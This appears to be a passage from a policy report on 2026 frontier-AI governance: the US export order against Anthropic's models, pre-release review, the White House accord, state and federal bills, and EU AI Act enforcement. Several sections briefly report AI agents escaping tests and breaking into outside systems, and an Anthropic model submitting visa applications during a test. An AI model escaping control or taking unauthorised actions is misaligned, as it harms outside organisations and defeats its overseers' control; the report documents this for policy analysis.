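The nationality rule also hurt American firms. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Legion argued that it could never win back the ground competitors would gain during the suspension. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

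Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models for the kind of weakness that had prompted the order. In a letter sent on June 14, security executives asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, arguing that defenders at companies had lost the best tools for finding and repairing flaws. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and Bloomberg more than 100.

In Europe, the debate shifted from how to get access to how to keep it. Five days after the order, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) wrote that Europe relies on models and platforms from the United States and China but has very little influence over them. ENISA's promised place in Glasswing was of limited use if an American official could suspend it. The June 26 permission reinforced this concern by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations while partners abroad kept waiting.

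HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their supplier contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of an important model. For a bank or hospital, this means having a second model that staff have already tested on the same work, and keeping prompts and records in a form that another supplier's system can use. A fallback from another American company would have helped in June, when the order named only Anthropic, but would not help if a later order covered several developers.

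Another order could also fall more heavily on foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it can collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. In June American customers lost access as well, and their complaints gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic can cut off only foreigners in future, fewer American voters and businesses will have a reason to object.

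### The request to OpenAI

On June 25, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before launch. An executive order on voluntary early access was three weeks old, and agencies had not yet worked out its procedures.

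OpenAI agreed and launched GPT-5.6 the next day for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer. DW reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration lifted the limits by July 8, after CAISI tested the model with help from OpenAI's engineers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

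It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was, since it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening and had good reason to comply with a request. But the request did much less damage than the order, because OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks for something they had never had, while Anthropic's lost a product they had begun to build into their work. This is a strong practical argument for staged releases, since widening access gradually is far less disruptive than giving it to everyone and then withdrawing it.

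### Models that nobody can recall

A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it on June 12 whatever the Commerce Department ordered. Officials would also have had less legal authority over the model, because American export rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely. CEPS points out, however, that people mostly obtain open models through GitHub and Hugging Face, which have strong ties to the United States, so an American order might still interrupt downloads and updates.

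This independence is the main appeal of a research commons, a shared stock of models, data and compute that researchers can use without a developer's permission. Scientists could repeat an experiment years later on the same model, even if its maker had retired it. They could also study the weights to learn how the model produces its answers, which customers who can only send it questions cannot do. A public testing body like Britain's would not have to stop mid-evaluation because another country's government had sent the developer an order. Researchers in poorer countries would gain most, if they could also get the compute to run the models.

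Mythos Preview is also the clearest case against publishing weights immediately. If Anthropic had published them in April, attackers could have used the model to look for thousands of flaws that software companies had not yet repaired. Anthropic later protected every Fable 5 user at once by adding its new classifier on its own servers, which it could not have done for copies on other people's computers.

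Withholding a model works only until someone else publishes an equivalent. On June 2 Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Uren thought it "somewhat likely" that people would run open-weight equivalents on their own machines in a year or two. CEPS cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular leaderboard, though that leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer and so is weak evidence about hacking. These estimates suggest that a closed release gains months or a couple of years, and the value of that time depends on how defenders use it.

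By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Funding the volunteers who maintain open-source software may therefore improve security as much as another list of approved users would. A developer could also wait to release a model's weights until the makers of the most important software have repaired the flaws it found. Older models could go into a research commons immediately, since they would give attackers little that they don't already have.

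Researchers would still want to study the newest models before that point. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually run projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also give outside researchers supervised access. Its location would be a problem, because an American host could receive the same kind of letter Anthropic did, and a foreign host would need a copy of the weights, the part of a model that American export law can most easily control.

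## How the United States came to review new models before release

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before releasing them, which is called pre-release review. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described this as the administration's first direct involvement in such testing.

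In January 2025, Trump told officials to end every measure the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced models. That July, his action plan treated a hands-off policy as the best way to beat China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift away from this policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. For months before that, he writes, officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI and mainly tried to preempt state safety laws.

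### The terms of the order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason alone. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The tests are classified, but a developer can ask whether its model is covered.

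A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public launch. If that stage took about two weeks, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, the public launch could come about six weeks after the government first got access.

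A May draft gave the government 90 days for review, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If rivals take six to twelve months to catch up, as Anthropic expected with Mythos, a 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of a developer's lead, and a 90-day review between a quarter and a half.

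The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) designed the review. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had tested models for years under agreements with developers, and lists CAISI's parent institute only as one of the bodies to consult. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in practice the centre has a role in testing models before release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) emphasizes the NSA's role, which suits a test that concerns only hacking.

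For defence, the order gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Officials also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few organisations of that size could have qualified for Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

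The order gives the government no power to stop a release, even if its testers find something alarming. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. To block a model, officials would have to rely on another law, as they did with export controls in June.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials had 60 days to work out the details and finished by the August 1 deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A White House official confirmed only that it was final and that industry partners would come to discuss it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House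 works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI.

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell from the order alone: which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether a participating developer could still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Anthropic's models in June. There is no sign that the White House had published the framework by early December.

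Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn what the agency looks for. Those reasons do not justify keeping the procedure secret, including who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can object. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. That objection applies to the government's test results as much as to the companies' claims.

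### Is it a licence?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Licensing normally begins with a law that forbids an activity without permission, and no such law exists for AI models. But after the June order against Anthropic, developers have good reason to agree to government requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. TechTarget adds that companies that hold or seek federal contracts may not feel free to decline a review.

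By December, some observers assumed that the government was already reviewing new models before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

The claim is hard to prove. The best evidence would be how the government responded to a developer that released a covered model without review. The tests are classified, so outsiders might not recognise such a case. Based on public information, "licensing" accurately describes the developers' incentives but not their legal position.

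The voluntary system also has disadvantages for developers compared with licensing. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, can expect a decision by a certain date and can challenge a refusal in court. A developer in the voluntary system has no published criteria, and under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company that wants certainty might therefore prefer a licensing law.

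### Whether secrecy helps the largest companies

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects instead that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the administration to publish the framework.

A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while its smaller rivals have to guess. A wrong guess is especially harmful to developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a released model to fix its safeguards if officials object.

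So far the disadvantage is probably small. The order covers only models that are very good at hacking, which few small companies can train. The harshest American intervention to date was also against Anthropic, one of the largest established companies. But if Anthropic's forecast was right, many more companies will have models as capable as Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027. They will then need to know rules that their larger competitors have had since August. Publishing the procedure while keeping the tests classified would remove most of the larger companies' advantage without weakening security much.

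### A testing centre with $10 million

The Commerce Department's testing centre changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for fifty people and leave nothing for computers, so the staff is presumably smaller.

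The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also run the centre. Sometime before August, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress asked why.

The centre can test only what developers agree to hand over, and it has no legal power to order a fix or hold back a release. The Associated Press compares it with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet.

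In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Anthropic's dealings with several offices before the June order support that explanation.

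Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the June dispute suggests why the centre's independence is worth protecting. By Anthropic's account, the centre thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards even though its own department had restricted the model. Experts would find it harder to disagree with such a decision if they worked for the officials making it. If the centre published its findings, outsiders could at least see when it disagreed with those officials.

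### The one-page accord of September 29

Over the summer, several companies' AI agents escaped from tests or broke into outside systems. Trump responded by inviting the industry's leaders to the White House, where he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The cloud suppliers Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

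The accord is one page long. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Judging by the schedule the companies later accepted, the other two are an internal safety team and technical controls on the models. The text also mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without describing them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described its standards as voluntary. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for a company that breaks it. By November the administration had not explained how it would check what the companies did. Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said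 it showed the companies "accepting responsibility".

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. An internal safety team can't do much if executives are free to ignore it, so the value of the accord depends largely on the outside auditors and the boards.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

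On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is a committee of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the defence under secretary involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

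An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The leaders of the SI Force, which had not yet formally met, then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until around February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other research that can be used for harm, and risks from models that escape control. That scope is wider than that of Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking. The meeting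 did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Michael's task is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. Anthropic would be expected to volunteer its worst mistakes to an official who has argued that it can't be trusted as a supplier. A reporting system works best when companies believe that reporting a problem promptly will harm them less than hiding it, and Anthropic has some reason to doubt that.

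The accord had set no dates, but on December 3 the six companies and the SI Force agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

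The December deadline requires a company to hire an auditor but sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet it by signing a contract on December 31. The auditor would start work a month before the company must have the standards that an auditor would normally check it against. Because the company hires the auditor, the auditor depends on it for pay, a weakness that Rosenbacke and colleagues also saw in embedded evaluators.

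Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", but the public deadlines still have some use because a company that misses one has to explain itself. The schedule would be more useful if each company also had to publish its auditor's name, what the auditor could examine and whom the auditor could warn.

### Three state laws

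While the federal government asked developers for voluntary commitments, three states passed laws imposing requirements on them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

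New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers can already register under it. Companies above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. Such a fine would hardly deter a large developer, though a public finding that it had hidden an incident might.

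Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time as New York's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The companies that signed the September accord promised to hire auditors at least a year before Illinois requires an audit, but their promise is not legally binding.

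The three laws mainly aim to inform the public, by making companies write down their own rules and disclose what goes wrong. None of them makes a developer get permission before releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in the state bills on these transparency requirements, even though the federal government had actively opposed state regulation. A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company did what it promised, although a company can easily pass that check by promising little.

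### From preemption to a federal minimum

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the states do, but would also have preempted state AI laws for three years. If Congress had passed it that summer, the preemption could have lasted until the summer of 2029, and Illinois might have lost the first year or more of its audits.

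The draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways and looser in others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Harm that built up over many small incidents could count as a catastrophe, and a company might have to report an event that had not yet hurt anyone. But the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Its list of reportable incidents also left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, an omission that looks serious after the summer's escapes.

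Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft fell short of that because it would have suspended state laws on child safety and consumer protection without providing an equivalent.

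There is a reasonable case for preemption because developers release the same model in all fifty states. Conflicting rules could force a developer to follow the strictest one everywhere or to write several reports on one incident. The three existing laws are similar enough that this burden is still modest, but it would grow if each state required a separate audit with different criteria. Congress could address that by making one audit or report count in every state, while preserving the states' power to ask for more.

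On July 23, seven weeks after their draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The act would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

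By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two other proposals: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff. Hashim and colleagues find that all three have the same basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable.

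MONITOR goes furthest, and FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would let the government act before any harm was done, and a statute could provide the criteria, deadlines and appeals that the present system lacks. But the regulator would need far more capacity than CAISSI has. An office that tested one model at a time, for 30 days each, could review twelve a year. Six developers with two new models each would use all of that capacity, and any other applicant would have to wait or receive a hurried review.

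### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI has supported some form of licensing for years. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal law. Its main proposal was a mandatory check before release, with a central role for the testing centre. OpenAI also proposed rules on whistleblowers and liability, and has separately asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint left its most important terms undefined, including the "severe risk" to which its duties apply. There is no agreed way to measure several of the dangers it names, including AI that improves itself. The blueprint would have the centre develop those methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still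 had not settled which incidents companies must report.

OpenAI's position is therefore weak evidence of how strict a rule it would accept. A company can sincerely want a mandatory test and still benefit from helping to write it, or from compliance costs that fall more heavily on smaller rivals. The proposal still matters politically, because when a leading developer asks for mandatory review, opponents find it harder to argue that any such rule would destroy the industry.

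### What a new president or Congress could undo

| Arrangement | Who could end it | What that would take | Who would want to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | The president | A new order | The agencies that run the tests; companies that have planned around them |
| The September accord | Each company, for itself | A decision to stop complying | The auditors, once companies have hired them |
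| The SI Force | The president | An announcement | Few people outside the administration |
| The testing centre | The administration, or Congress through its budget | A reorganisation or a cut | OpenAI; researchers who rely on its findings |
| The three state laws | Each state's legislature, or Congress for all of them | A new statute | Safety, consumer and family groups |

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and Trump's treatment of Biden's AI measures shows how readily a successor might do so. The practices that develop around an order can last longer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for a 30-day review in their release schedules, and suggested that the voluntary framework could become the foundation for fuller federal oversight. Once the NSA has trained staff and built tests, and developers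 have planned their launches around them, a new administration may find it easier to keep the review than to start again. These are the learning and coordination effects that Pierson describes.

Secrecy limits this, because people can't easily defend a procedure they have never read, and that makes the framework easy to abolish. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the NSA set its threshold too high and missed a dangerous model, or too low and delayed a harmless one, outside experts could not point to the error.

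The state laws are better protected. To override them, Congress would need majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to overcome his veto. The laws also have organised defenders. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies urged Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. The coalition also asked for mandatory audits, arguing that voluntary agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

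The federal bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again and could reuse the text and the alliances behind it, but earlier committee votes would not carry over.

Audits are likely to gain supporters fastest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in the bill's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, because he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. If the six companies hire auditors by the end of December and Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, firms will build businesses on that work and oppose any repeal. Their support could preserve a useful check through a change of government, but it could also preserve a poor one if lawmakers base audit standards on what the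 first auditors already know how to measure.

The thresholds in the state laws could also become outdated. A company with modest revenue may one day train a dangerous model cheaply and avoid the heavier duties. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Only the legislature can make the change.

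## The European Union's AI Act: a law with built-in means of revision

While Congress debates its bills, the European Union already enforces a law on advanced AI. The AI Act also binds foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Unlike their counterparts in California, EU officials can change some of their law's terms without new legislation, including the threshold for its strictest duties on models.

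### A late addition

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal treated AI as a product, an approach that *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) compares with laws in South Korea and Vietnam. The rules depended on what an AI system was for. Software that ranks job applicants would be "high-risk" and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can do both jobs.

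The member states' governments, acting through the Council, agreed on their version of the Act on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They left most questions about general-purpose AI for later. Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, included duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn, but negotiators reached a deal on December 9. The Act appeared in the EU's official journal on July 12, 2024, according to European Sources Online, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

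In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk credits the legislators with adapting to a major change in the technology while they were still negotiating the bill. It took them about a year, which is quick for the EU. They were also lucky, because if ChatGPT had appeared two years later, they would have had to amend a finished law.

### What developers have to do

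Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*). Providers whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply (ITM, 2025). Developers who release models under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the models carry "systemic risk".

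A model poses systemic risk, roughly, if it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Providers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that store it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40% of that, so 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month. California's threshold is ten times higher.

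A provider has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has reached the threshold, but can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the criteria, which include the quality of the training data, test results and the model's reach in the European market. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models than any American state does, and more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. But unlike Illinois's law, the Act doesn't require outside evaluation.

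A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At the first rate, the compute used to train frontier models grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the threshold catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional. At the second rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about a ninth as many two years later, and stay below the threshold. Officials can designate models below the threshold, which helps with the second problem if they notice them.

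A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

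### Powers and fines

For the first year the Commission could not penalise a developer that ignored these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in every quarter of a year matched that of the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion, or two thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its annual turnover.

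### Ways to change the Act

The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Depending on what needs changing, the Office can work with the companies on a new code, or the EU's institutions can use one of three more formal procedures.

| Method | What it can change | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code of practice | The steps by which companies can show that they comply | The AI Office and the companies; the Commission then assesses the code | No fixed period |
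| Delegated act | The compute threshold, the criteria for designating models and the documents developers must keep | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, or six if Parliament or the Council extends the period |
| Scheduled review | Nothing directly, though it can lead to a proposal | The Commission | By August 2028 for the AI Office; by August 2029 for the whole Act, then every four years |
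| Full amendment | Anything in the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | About eight months for the 2026 amendment |

Delegated acts are the best way to update an outdated threshold. The Commission can use them to raise or lower the number and to add other measures of a model's ability. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives it this power for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though changes already made to a threshold would stand. This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended in California. But delegated acts can cover only details, so the Commission can't use them to create a new duty or remove an exemption.

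Scheduled reviews are much slower. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will grow 256- to 625-fold in the four years between full reviews. The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but that check doesn't cover the duties on models. The 2028 review of the AI Office may be the most useful, because the Commission will have to report whether the office has enough powers and staff. The Commission can also propose an amendment at any time.

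The code of practice is the easiest part to revise, and the 2026 amendment made it easier still. The Commission can no longer approve the code through a formal legal act and only has to publish an assessment of whether it is adequate. But companies can refuse to sign a stricter version, which gives the AI Office a reason to keep the code acceptable to the companies it supervises.

### The digital omnibus

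The EU tested the fourth method with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The process took 250 days, about a fifth as long as the original Act took.

The main change was a delay. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The legislators also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

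The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Business leaders had also pressed for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral AI, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the EU's report on competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. It is harder to tell how much American pressure contributed. The companies got less than they wanted, since the duties on models began on schedule in August 2025.

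The amendment seems to have weakened an existing duty, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, states that it rolled back nothing already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. They now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

The omnibus shows that the EU can amend the Act within a year, at least when businesses want relief and a deadline is approaching. It is weaker evidence that the EU could add a costly duty on developers as quickly, although the new bans show that an amendment can also tighten the law. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules before anyone had seen them work, because of poor preparation and not evidence about the rules' effects. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the text appeared "at the very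 last minute". Companies that had prepared for August 2 got nine days' notice that the delay was final.

### What the AI Office can do with 145 people

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. There were 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 enforcement staff, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, thinks the office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models.

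The omnibus will make that harder. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many of the applications, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to look into one of these applications, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The amended Act entitles the office to "adequate resources" but doesn't set an amount.

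A headcount also doesn't show how many of these people could test a frontier model for hacking ability. The office can hire outside experts, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a systemic risk. The legislators evidently worried about the office's expertise, because they urged the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge.

The AI Office has a clear legal advantage over the American testing centre because it can demand access to a model, including its source code. But the June order that cut Europeans off from two Anthropic models makes it plausible that the Commerce Department would forbid a developer to comply with such a demand. The office could then keep the model off the European market, but it could not find out whether the model was dangerous.

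### The first cases

The AI Office's first inquiries concern the summer's escapes, in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

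Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Officials also want to know whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU.

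The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests.

One reply is that the duties begin long before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's life from its main training run and applies the duties throughout. If a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission could therefore ask how carefully the developer assessed the risks of testing it. A weaker reply is that the agents attacked real organisations, so the tests took place in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial meant to gather data outside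 a laboratory, and nobody planned these escapes.

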